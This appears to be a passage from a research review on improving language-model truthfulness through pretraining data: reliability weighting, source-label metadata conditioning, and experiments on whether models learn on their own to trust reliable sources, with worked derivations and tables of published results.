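Developers can use a document's score to remove it, to change how often they sample it in training, or to multiply its loss by a weight. These methods are nearly equivalent, since removal is a weight of zero and sampling a document twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight. Sampling low-scoring documents less often saves computing time, whereas weighting the loss requires processing every document in full. The benefit of repeating the best documents is limited. Muennighoff and colleagues, cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same data.

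A short derivation shows what the weights do. Suppose that each document answers the same question, and that a model ignores everything else in the document, so it has to assign a single probability q(a) to each answer a. If W(a) is the total weight of the documents that give answer a, then

weighted loss = −Σ W(a) × ln q(a), over all answers a

The probabilities must add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. Moving a tiny amount ε of probability from answer b to answer a changes the loss by

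ε × [W(b)/q(b) − W(a)/q(a)]

At the minimum, no such move lowers the loss, so W(a)/q(a) must be the same for every answer. This means that

q(a) = W(a) / total weight of all documents

The best-fitting probability of an answer is therefore the weighted share of documents that give it.

Suppose a myth appears on 900 pages and the correction on 100. With equal weights, the model gives the correct answer a 10 percent probability. Reducing each myth page's weight to 0.2 lowers the myth's total weight to 180 and raises the correct answer's probability to 100/280, or 36 percent. The two answers are equally likely when a correct page counts nine times as much as a myth page, and the correct answer reaches 90 percent when a correct page counts 81 times as much.

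Real scores would seldom differ that much, because most sites that repeat a popular misconception are accurate about other things. If the myth pages averaged 0.7 and the correct pages 0.9, weighting by score would raise the correct answer's share only from 10 to 12.5 percent. Poor coverage also limits the gain. If a list of bad sites covers one in twenty of the myth pages and reduces their weight to 0.2, while every other page keeps a weight of 1, the correct answer's share rises only to 10.4 percent. Removing every unrated site would avoid this problem but discard nearly the whole web.

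The formula uses only counts and weights, neither of which depends on whether an answer is true. If the 100 correct pages were on low-rated sites with a weight of 0.2, the correct answer's share would fall from 10 to 2 percent. Weighting can only reproduce the raters' judgment, including any mistake common to the highly rated sites.

Weighted training also uses the scores less effectively than truth discovery does. Suppose three independent sources give one value and two give another, and all five have a reliability of 0.9. ACCU, with ten possible wrong values, assigns the first value a probability of about 99 percent. The model in the derivation assigns it only 60 percent, because its best fit matches each value's share of the total weight. Developers could instead weight each claim by its estimated probability of being true, but they would first have to find the claims in the text and decide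 which ones concern the same data item.

Real models use context, so the formula applies separately to each context a model can tell apart. If every page in a context has the same weight, the weight cancels out. A large, well-trained model that continues an astrology blog should therefore predict much the same text whether such blogs have a weight of 1 or 0.2. The weights matter more when the context could come from either a high- or a low-scoring page, such as a plain question.

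If the myth pages are removed entirely, the model may also fail to recognize a myth when a user brings it up, or be unable to explain why people believe it. Pages that debunk the myth would help if the filter keeps them, as would giving the myth pages a small weight instead of zero. The closest evidence is about toxic text. According to Mohri and colleagues, Kenneth Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that including toxic text in pretraining makes toxic behavior easier to remove afterward.

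### What current filters select for

Developers already filter their corpora heavily, but not for factual reliability. The filter for GPT-3, an early and influential example, was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. None of these features makes an article more accurate, and the filter's scores did not match factuality ratings of news sources. Such a filter can therefore remove text from some regions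 and in some styles without making the corpus more reliable.

Newer filters often look for educational value. The filter for FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus, was trained on grades from a Llama model and scores pages from 0 to 5. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on different corpora and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on pages with an educational score of 4 or 5 gave an average of 11.8, while training on pages with a score of 0 or 1 gave 8.8. Training on DCLM, a corpus built with another quality filter, gave 13.8.

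Some of these benchmarks test trivia and school science, so part of the gain may be better factual knowledge, but none tests popular misconceptions. A clear lesson on how different parts of the tongue taste sweet, sour, salty and bitter could get a high educational score even though it is false. The average also depends on the format of the training text. When half of that text consisted of web pages that a small model had rewritten as math problems, the average rose to 15.3, although nobody had checked the facts on those pages.

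*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) filters single lines instead of whole pages. GPT-2 models trained on the filtered text scored higher on the HellaSwag benchmark than models trained on the unfiltered text, even with up to 25 percent less data. But HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, so it doesn't measure factual accuracy.

Mohri and colleagues question whether such filters are needed. In their sample of the web, keeping only pages identified as English left 28 percent of the text, and the full DCLM filter left 2 percent. They trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on five filtered versions. Small models did better with filtering, but the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss on three reference corpora once models had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough. They estimate that for a full crawl of 240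 trillion tokens, training would take about 10³⁰ operations before the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite.

The larger models even benefited from added pages whose words were in random order, apparently because they could tell these pages from normal text and still learn from them which words occur together. By contrast, Mohri and colleagues expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital of France if enough normal-looking pages give it as Copenhagen. So with enough computing power, filtering out junk may have little benefit, but reducing the weight of false claims would still help.

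How often this matters depends on how common such pages are. Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for keywords from exam questions in four subjects and had GPT5-mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer.

| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Refuting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
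| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumber refuting ones by at least 12 to 1. At that ratio, even a model that ignores context would give the correct answer a probability above 92 percent, so weighting could improve little. But Mohri and colleagues chose subjects with rare keywords, such as medical genetics, and most people who write about medical genetics know something about it. The result doesn't apply to common superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the full crawl may learn some inaccuracies.

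No published experiment seems to have filtered or weighted pretraining text by the factual reliability of its sources and then measured whether the model became more truthful. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes closest. It describes removing incorrect claims from documents used for fine-tuning, a short later stage of training, and measuring how often the resulting models made things up. Pretraining uses far more text, so these results may not apply to it.

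Researchers could test the reliability scores directly by training one model with weights from the real scores and another with the same scores shuffled among the sites, then comparing the models' answers on popular misconceptions. The model trained with shuffled scores would show how much of any change came simply from weighting some sites more than others.

### Learning the weights from results

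Developers can also choose weights by their effect on the trained model, without rating sources. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start with a small set of trusted examples, the target set. Their program trains a model for a while with the current weights and calculates how slightly increasing each weight would have changed the model's loss on the target set. It then raises the weights whose increase would have lowered this loss, reduces the others and continues training.

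A separate weight for every example would be impractical in a large corpus, so one version computes the weight from an embedding of the example:

weight = ln(1 + e^(b + Σ cⱼxⱼ))

The x values are the numbers in the embedding, and the program learns b and the c values. The formula always gives a positive result and can weight examples the program has never seen. Weights learned with a small model can also be used to train a much larger one.

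Driss and colleagues tested the method on reward models, not on pretraining. Reward models learn from people's choices between two answers to predict which answer people will prefer. The researchers used 155,577 such choices for training and a target set of 6,796 comparisons in math, science and coding. The learned weights reduced the loss on separate test examples to 0.578, which was 15 percent lower than with equal weights. The best method that only selected examples had a loss of 0.619.

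These weights measure how useful an example is for the target set, not how reliable its source is. To make a pretrained model more truthful this way, developers would need a target set of questions with carefully checked answers, including some where the most common answer is wrong. The people who choose those answers would have the influence that site raters have in the other methods. The formula could also lower the loss by favoring an encyclopedic style or the target set's topics, so a fair test would have to use misconceptions about other topics.

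## Telling the model where each document came from

Metadata conditioning puts a label, usually the source website's address, in front of each document and, unlike weighting, keeps every document at full weight. With the label, the model can learn that one site gives a certain height for Everest without learning that height as the general answer.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained an early model of this kind, with 1.63 billion parameters. They took its labels, which they called control codes, from structure that already accompanied the text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, turned the idea into a simple recipe for general pretraining, called MeCo:

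1. For the first 90 percent of training, put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document.
2. Compute the loss only on the document itself. The model reads the address but pays no penalty for failing to predict it.
3. For the last 10 percent, train on documents without labels.

The last step lets the model work on prompts without labels. A model that saw labels throughout training averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes a variant whose labels give each text's type, language, domain and source. That model first learned to predict the labels as well as the text, and its developers removed the labels from the loss later in training.

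### Learning what each source says

Ordinary pretraining fits P(text), the probability of a text in the corpus as a whole. Metadata conditioning fits P(text | source), its probability given where it came from. The two are related by a sum over all sources s:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far, s) × P(s | text so far)

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with Wikipedia and Reddit as the two sources. A label identifies the source, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the text so far.

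Suppose an encyclopedia has 100 pages that give Everest's height, 90 with the current figure of 29,032 feet and 10 with the old 29,035. A forum has 900 such pages, 90 with the current figure and 810 with the old one. The best-fitting probability of the current figure then depends on what precedes it:

| What the model has read | Probability of 29,032 |
|---|---|
| Nothing that points to either source | 18% |
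| An opening 20 times as common in the encyclopedia as in the forum | 65% |
| The encyclopedia's label | 90% |
| The forum's label | 10% |

With labels, the average loss on this token falls from 0.47 to 0.33, so training rewards the model for using them. In effect, the model learns that the encyclopedia gives 29,032 and the forum gives 29,035. But the loss would fall by the same amount if the encyclopedia had the old figure and the forum had the new one, so training rewards the model for learning how the sources differ, regardless of which is right.

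Castillo and colleagues point out that when a model has no source labels, whoever writes the prompt controls which source the model infers. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the model toward what Reddit users would write next. Castillo and colleagues therefore supply labels through a separate input that the text cannot alter, although their labels describe a passage's content rather than its source.

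### Faster training, and why the studies disagree

Gao and colleagues found that MeCo raised the average score on the ten benchmarks, which mostly test school subjects and everyday reasoning, by 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters, 1.0 for 1.6 billion, 0.6 for 3 billion and 0.6 for 8 billion. With MeCo, the 1.6-billion-parameter model reached an average of 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion to match it, so MeCo needed a third less data. Each result comes from a single training run, but when Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of one run with different data, the average varied by only about 0.1.

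They also replaced each address with a random string, so pages from the same site still shared a label, but the label had no meaning. The average stayed at 56.7. Labels that gave only the address's ending, such as "org", did worse, at 56.2. The model apparently benefited from knowing which pages belong together, even without a recognizable site name. If a model trained on random strings treats Wikipedia's pages differently, it must have learned to do so from the pages.

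Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested several labels on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that only web addresses helped, while labels for topic or educational quality brought no clear gain. Training on 60 billion tokens with full addresses gave the same benchmark average as training on 100 billion without labels. MeCo's recipe also brought no clear gain, possibly because the corpus, model and test software differed from MeCo's.

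Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, extended this experiment and found that quality scores can help after all. The difference was rounding. The earlier labels had rounded each page's educational score to 3, 4 or 5, since the corpus left out pages with lower scores. The new labels kept another digit, which gave 26 possible values, and with them the model again needed only 60 billion tokens. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks after 100 billion tokens:

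| Label before each document | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address, after the site name | 46.9 |
| Educational score, 3 values | 46.6 |
| Educational score, 26 values | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, no fixed list | 47.3 |
| The same five new tokens every time | 47.1 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that labels must be fine-grained. This fits the results for each pair of coarse and fine labels, but granularity can't be the whole explanation, because labels with 26 educational scores helped and labels with 576 combinations of topic and format did not. The differences are also small, and the researchers did three training runs only for the versions that beat the ordinary model.

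The site name is the part of a web address relevant to source reliability, but it brought only half the gain of the full address. The rest of the address often briefly summarizes the page, so the model can predict some of the text by copying words from it. Putting the same five tokens before every document helped almost as much as the site name, even though those tokens carry no information about the source. Combining addresses with fine-grained quality scores brought no lasting gain over using either alone.

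### Making room for useful facts

Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why labels might help. The model may learn to concentrate on useful sources, or it may organize the corpus better without learning which groups are good. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) provides evidence that the first can happen, at least with artificial data.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how much information about these people a model stored per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, that amount could fall by a factor of 20, even when the model saw each useful fact 100 times. Adding a special token at the start of every useful biography limited the loss to a factor of two. If the model saw each useful fact 300 times, the token removed the loss. Nobody had told the model that the token marked useful text. They compare adding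 the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and expect models to discover by themselves which sites are rich in knowledge.

The junk in this experiment, however, was rarely repeated rather than false. It consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared 0.2 times or less on average, so the model had almost no chance to learn them. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm, even without the special token. The token marked text that was worth memorizing because it would come up again. Popular misconceptions also come up often, so the same mechanism could lead a model to memorize them.

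### When labels do harm

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labels can make a model worse at short prompts. They generated artificial sentences from 32 grammars, each defined by five either-or choices. Half of the training sentences had labels that revealed some of these choices, and the other half had none. The models then had to complete sentences without labels. The table gives the share of grammatical results by the number of tokens in the prompt:

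| Choices the labels revealed | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The formula for P(next token) explains this pattern. Its first factor is the probability of the next token given each source, and its second is the probability that the text comes from that source. Labels make the first factor easier to learn, but a model that reads the source from a label gets less practice at inferring it. The labels still help after a long prompt, which makes the source easy to infer, but after a short prompt the model fails to identify the grammar. The average loss on unlabeled text was the same for all the models, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the problem.

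The results on real text look similar. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, document URLs raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when five worked examples preceded each question, but only to 46.9 without examples. Many people ask a chatbot a single short question with no examples, which is the case where URLs helped less.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, also found that a label at the start of a document can hurt later answers that lack one. They wanted a model to name the training document behind each answer so that a reader could check it. They gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people its own identifier and trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach the model to cite, and tested it on the other half.

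Citation accuracy depended heavily on the position of the identifier. The model cited poorly when the identifier appeared only at the start or only at the end of a document. With the identifier after every sentence, it answered 88.8 percent of questions correctly, and its first citation was right for 47.3 percent of those answers, so it got both right about 42 percent of the time. Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by 80 percent. Placing each identifier once at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

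A citation would let someone look up a source's reliability after the model has answered. But Khalifa and colleagues placed every fact in exactly one document, so their model never had to choose which of several conflicting sources to cite.

### Effects on misconceptions

Gao and colleagues included TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, among their ten benchmarks. The scores don't show a consistent effect:

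| Model and corpus | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |

MeCo did better than the baseline in all three comparisons at 1.6 billion parameters and worse at every other size. Across the four sizes trained on DCLM, MeCo's average score is within 0.1 point of the baseline's. The test has 817 questions, so if each answer counts as right or wrong, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The gain on C4 is too large to attribute to this sampling error, but it comes from only one training run with each method.

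A higher score on this test can also mean that a model has learned less. As the ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on more text, its average over the ten benchmarks rose from 48.7 to 55.7 while its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 to 35.2. The model trained with labels throughout, which did worst overall, scored 41.0 on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues had also found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. Some of MeCo's gains may therefore come from learning the misconceptions less well.

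Labels can also influence a model when it answers. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Putting these addresses before the questions raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2 and the ordinary model's from 55.7 to 55.8. On OpenBookQA the gain was only 0.4 points. Their introduction reports a 6-point gain on commonsense questions from the invented quiz site, but the detailed results list a gain of that size for www.factmonster.com, a real trivia site, when the model saw no worked examples.

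On TruthfulQA, the invented address www.factcheckfun.com raised MeCo's score by 1.6 points and the ordinary model's by 1.9, so training with labels doesn't explain the improvement. When both models wrote freely after the address en.wikipedia.org, an automatic classifier rated their texts as less toxic, and the reduction was larger for MeCo. But Wikipedia's articles are polite as well as mostly accurate, and this test measured only toxicity.

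### What a direct test would look like

The closest existing experiment is about places rather than reliability. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without labels for web address, country and continent. They then tested the models on 1,700 questions, such as which agency releases census numbers, each paired with two countries that have different answers. A model succeeded if its preferred answer changed to the correct one when the country in the prompt changed.

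The prompt named the country for both kinds of model, so the comparison isolates the effect of labels in training. With labels, the success rate rose from 6.0 to 7.8 percent at 1 billion parameters and from 21.4 to 24.1 percent at 3 billion. Labels helped the models connect claims with the places they came from, though most of the 3-billion-parameter model's success came from the prompt alone. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of training, the model predicted that continent's news worse, and labels did not make up for the missing text. Both answers to each question were correct in their own country, so the test did not measure whether labels help a model choose a true claim over a false one.

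Researchers could adapt this design to reliability by putting each site's reliability score before its pages. As with weighting, they would need a second model trained on shuffled scores. Random strings worked as well as real addresses, so a gain over a model trained without labels could come from grouping alone. Researchers would then ask all three models the same questions, each preceded by a label for high reliability.

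If the real scores helped, the researchers could next test what the model had learned to associate with the label. They could remove the labels from all training pages about one subject, such as nutrition, and check whether the high-reliability label still improved answers about it. They could also ask the model about errors that most high-scoring sites share, to see whether it had learned only what such sites say.

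No published pretraining experiment seems to have told a model how reliable each document's source is and tested whether this made the model more truthful. The scores in *Beyond URLs* measure educational value, and none of its nine benchmarks tests misconceptions. *Taken out of context* (2023) varied the reliability of two invented news sources, but only in fine-tuning.

### Choosing a source at answer time

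Even if every label is correct, someone must choose which one to put before a question. In the Everest example, adding the encyclopedia's label raises the probability of the current height from 18 to 90 percent, but only because the person who chose it already knew that the encyclopedia was more reliable. A developer could make that choice once for all users. However, the model would then also repeat the encyclopedia's errors, and on subjects the encyclopedia doesn't cover, it would have to predict what such an encyclopedia might say.

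Without a label, the model relies on its estimate of where the text comes from, which depends on who tends to write such text. The question "How tall is Everest?" appears often on forums but seldom in encyclopedias, so asking it may lead the model toward forums, the less reliable source.

A stronger use of the label can make matters worse. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* describes a way to exaggerate its effect, which gives each possible next token a score of

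P(token without label) × [P(token with label) / P(token without label)]^γ

and rescales the scores to add up to 1. With γ = 1 this is the ordinary labeled prediction. With γ = 1.5, the value used in most of the paper's tests of this method, the encyclopedia's label would raise the current height to 98 percent, although only 90 percent of the encyclopedia's pages give it. If those pages had the wrong height, the method would exaggerate the error just as much.

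Keskar and colleagues also used their model in reverse, to estimate which source a given text most resembles. This doesn't identify the reliable source either. In the example, 90 encyclopedia pages and 90 forum pages give the current height, so the figure alone is equally likely to have come from the encyclopedia or the forum.

In principle, truth discovery could make the choice. A program could ask the model the same questions repeatedly, each time after a different site's label, and treat each answer as that site's claim. But the same model would produce all the answers. If a site had never mentioned a subject, the model might fill in the most common answer in the corpus, and the program would count the site as one more independent source for that answer.

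## Whether models learn by themselves which sources to trust

If a model learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during training, nobody would have to choose a source when it answers a question. Ordinary training somewhat favors this, because a page with correct facts helps a model predict what other pages say about the same subjects more than a page full of errors does. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tests whether a model can learn this difference between sources, and whether that changes how it learns from them later.

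### Tags with a good or a bad record

The experiment used 4,000 famous people, each with an alias of random letters. A definition links an alias to a person, and a question–answer pair states a fact about that person under the alias. Every definition also contains a tag, a random six-character string that represents a source.

Training had two stages. In stage 1, definitions with one tag always fit the question–answer pairs, and definitions with the other tag never did. Stage 2 consisted only of definitions, for people and aliases that stage 1 had left out. With made-up tags, the texts look like this:

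| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | hjkzpm abc Socrates |
| Stage 1, question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | Where did abc live? UK |
| Stage 2, definition | qwerty bgn Darwin | hjkzpm qwe Curie |
| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

The test counts an answer as correct if it fits the stage 2 definition, regardless of that definition's tag. A model that believes both definitions should therefore do equally well on both test questions. Any difference must come from what the tags meant in stage 1.

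Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Pythia 2.8B and repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, aliases and groupings of people. After stage 2, the model answered questions about aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the question asked directly for the name behind an alias. The researchers call the effect *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. Nothing in stage 2 rewarded this change. That stage contained no questions, and the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definitions equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering.

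The unreliable tag did not cancel a definition's influence. In stage 1, the model did slightly worse on people with a misleading definition than on people with none, even though it had trained on five question–answer pairs that contradicted the definition.

One result is hard to fit into this account. Some stage 2 definitions had a third tag, which was new to the model. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the definition had the new tag rather than the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why. The reliable tag did better when they trained the model on the text of both stages together. If the first result holds more widely, a model could learn to discount bad sources without learning to favor good ones, and an unknown website could then influence it as much as one with a perfect record.

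### What strengthens or weakens the effect

No real website is always right or always wrong, so the experimenters also made the tags less dependable. When each tag appeared equally often with correct and false definitions, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they fit the question–answer pairs. The tags had more effect as they became more dependable. When the good tag appeared with correct definitions 95 percent of the time and the bad tag with false ones 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed the good tag's false definitions more than the bad tag's correct ones, even though answers in its training text contradicted those false definitions and supported the correct ones. A source's good record can thus outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim, which would make a model more likely to absorb a mostly reliable source's occasional mistakes.

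Word order mattered too. When the alias came after the person's name, the model could hardly answer direct questions about the alias, and the tags made no difference to its answers. This difficulty is an instance of the "reversal curse", in which models that learn "A is B" tend not to learn "B is A". The tag worked before or after the alias, but when it came after the name, it had no effect on direct questions and a weaker effect on the others. Web pages often name the source after the claim, in a footnote or at the end of a sentence, and a model may learn less about reliability from such pages.

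Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. This may be partly because the setup works only if a model already knows, for instance, that Socrates did not live in the UK. The same team also found the effect in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and in larger versions of GPT-Neo, another open model. The effect was weaker with questions about films and books. Results for T5, a model with a different architecture, were unclear. A very small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak effect. An image classifier trained with patterns in place of tags did much better with the reliable pattern, as long as its training data included enough aliases. The effect therefore doesn't depend on anything a model learned from web text.

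### Two possible mechanisms

The first explanation concerns gradients. A gradient lists how the loss on a text would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If g(d) is the gradient for a definition, g(q) the gradient for a related question–answer pair and η the step size, a step on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

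−η × |g(d)| × |g(q)| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. When they point in similar directions, cos θ is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. In stage 1, such an alignment is useful for definitions with the reliable tag and harmful for those with the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured cos θ after stage 1, using definitions that the model had not yet trained on. It was higher for those with the reliable tag. The gradients for these definitions and their questions were also longer, which increases the effect of each step further.

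The cause of the alignment is less certain. Training on small random batches of text is known to favor parameter settings at which the gradients of different batches agree, and this tendency weakens as batches grow. The effect of the tags also weakened with larger batches and practically vanished when each batch contained the whole dataset. But the model then did worse on every kind of question, so batch size may have acted in some other way. If small batches are necessary, the effect could be weaker in pretraining, which normally uses very large ones.

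The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store the two kinds of definitions in slightly different places among its parameters and learn in stage 1 to retrieve mainly from where the useful ones are. New definitions with the reliable tag would then be stored in the same place. To test this, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to identify an alias's original tag while the model processed a question about that alias. The probe did no better than chance with the standard word order, but it succeeded when the tag stood between the alias and the name. At least with the standard order, then, the model probably doesn't check an alias's tag when it answers, though it may still retrieve only from where reliable definitions are stored. The two explanations are compatible, since one describes how the behavior arises and the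 other how the model might carry it out.

The failed probe matters for anyone hoping to find a reliability score inside a model, because a source's record can affect how much the model learns from it without being detectable in each fact. Models do retain other information about a fact's history. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) trained a model on six sets of facts in turn, and its probes could tell the first set from the last with over 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy was still 63 percent after 30 further rounds of training on all six sets mixed together. A model could in principle use this information to prefer newer claims to older ones, but the study did not test whether it does.

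*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests a higher-level interpretation, that the model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation of why the source's statements do or don't fit the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly suggest that the tags come to mean something like "is" and "is not". They add that this interpretation would not have let them predict the result, because training never rewards the model for applying those meanings to new definitions.

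### A preference for formal text

Random tags show that a model can learn such a distinction. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether pretrained models already make similar distinctions between kinds of writing. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. They wrote the two versions in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel, with five differently worded texts for each version. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on all the texts, then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the two versions. The preference score is the percentage of cases in which the model gave the first style's version the higher probability, so 50 means no preference.

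| Styles compared | Birth date | Average of the other four facts | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3 | 50.9 | 50.3 |
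| Social media over novel | 52.9 | 49.5 | 50.2 |

The model favored both formal styles over both informal ones, but had no clear preference within either pair. Much of the effect comes from birth dates. For the other facts, the model favored scientific reports over social media only 55 percent of the time.

Three other models of about the same size also favored newspapers over social media. Pythia-6.9B scored 77.3, and two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, scored 57.2 and 60.1. The three models scored between 53.3 and 58.8 for favoring good spelling over poor spelling. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers.

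These scores do not prove that the model has learned which kinds of writing are more reliable. In a separate test without conflicts, LLaMA-2 also learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific prose, possibly because such prose states a birth date plainly, whereas a novel adds phrases like "once upon a time". Facts that are easier to learn would also win more conflicts. Li and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that the test statements happened to resemble newspaper prose. When they rewrote the statements in the style of a novel, newspapers still beat novels, with a score of 64.8.

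### Invented newspapers

To explain the preferences, Li and colleagues propose the *consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns which features of a text, such as its style or named source, tend to occur in texts that agree with the rest of the training data. When two texts conflict, it favors the one whose features are more strongly associated with agreement. This behavior would also fit the idea that a model groups truthful writers into a persona, but the hypothesis concerns only agreement, not truth.

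They tested it with two sets of newspaper names, A and B, that the model could not have known. A biography that named its source began with "According to" and one of these names. For some of the invented people (the evidence group), the training text contained one biography from a newspaper in set A, a conflicting one from set B, and further biographies without a named source. Of these, m agreed with A and n agreed with B. For everyone else (the test group), there was only one biography from each set. Counting the claims about a person in the test group therefore always gives a tie, which only the newspapers' records on other people can break.

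When m and n were both 5, the preference score for the test group was close to 50. As the ratio shifted further toward A, the score rose for all five kinds of facts. At 9 to 1, the preference grew during training and leveled off around the tenth pass through the data. The model also learned a less obvious cue. In another version, every biography that named a source cited the same invented newspaper, but A's volume numbers were below 1,000 and B's were above, and the preference still followed the majority.

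The same procedure could reverse the preference for newspapers over novels. With no unattributed biographies, the model strongly favored newspapers. When the unattributed biographies supported both styles equally, the score fell to about 50, and when nine out of ten agreed with the novels, the model favored the novels. This is the best evidence that the original preference could have come from agreement in the pretraining data. It shows that agreement can change a preference in fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that agreement created the original one.

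*Taken out of context* found a similar result in 2023 with a much larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The training text described 60 fictional chatbots, and two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet's version. The model was then tested on what the other 20 did. It gave TechNews's version 98 percent of the time when TechNews had been right about all 40, 100 percent when TechNews had been right about 90 percent of them, and 92 percent when TechNews had been right about 75 percent. When the outlets were equally reliable, it gave TechNews's version 60 percent of the time.

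In the third case, the model chose TechNews much more often than the 75 percent that would match the outlets' records. A model can therefore choose a moderately more reliable source in nearly every disagreement, including the quarter in which that source is wrong. But the model only had to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

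### Agreement without a check for copying

These experiments closely resemble truth discovery. In both, a source's record on some data items settles disagreements on others, without anyone supplying the right answers. In ACCU, the reliability-weighted voting method described earlier, two reliable sources can outvote three weaker ones, much as the reliable tag could outweigh the question–answer pairs.

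LLaMA-2 uses the evidence less efficiently than ACCU, though. Suppose six of the ten unattributed biographies agree with newspaper A for every person in the evidence group. If ACCU treats each biography as an independent source, it will rate A as right about all these people and B as right about none, and it will then choose A's version for practically everyone in the test group. LLaMA-2's preference instead rose gradually with the size of the majority. Some caution might be welcome, but the gradual rise probably reflects how weakly the model learned the pattern. The score counts only which version the model gives a higher probability, so a model that had fully learned that unattributed text agrees with A 60 percent of the time would also have chosen A nearly always.

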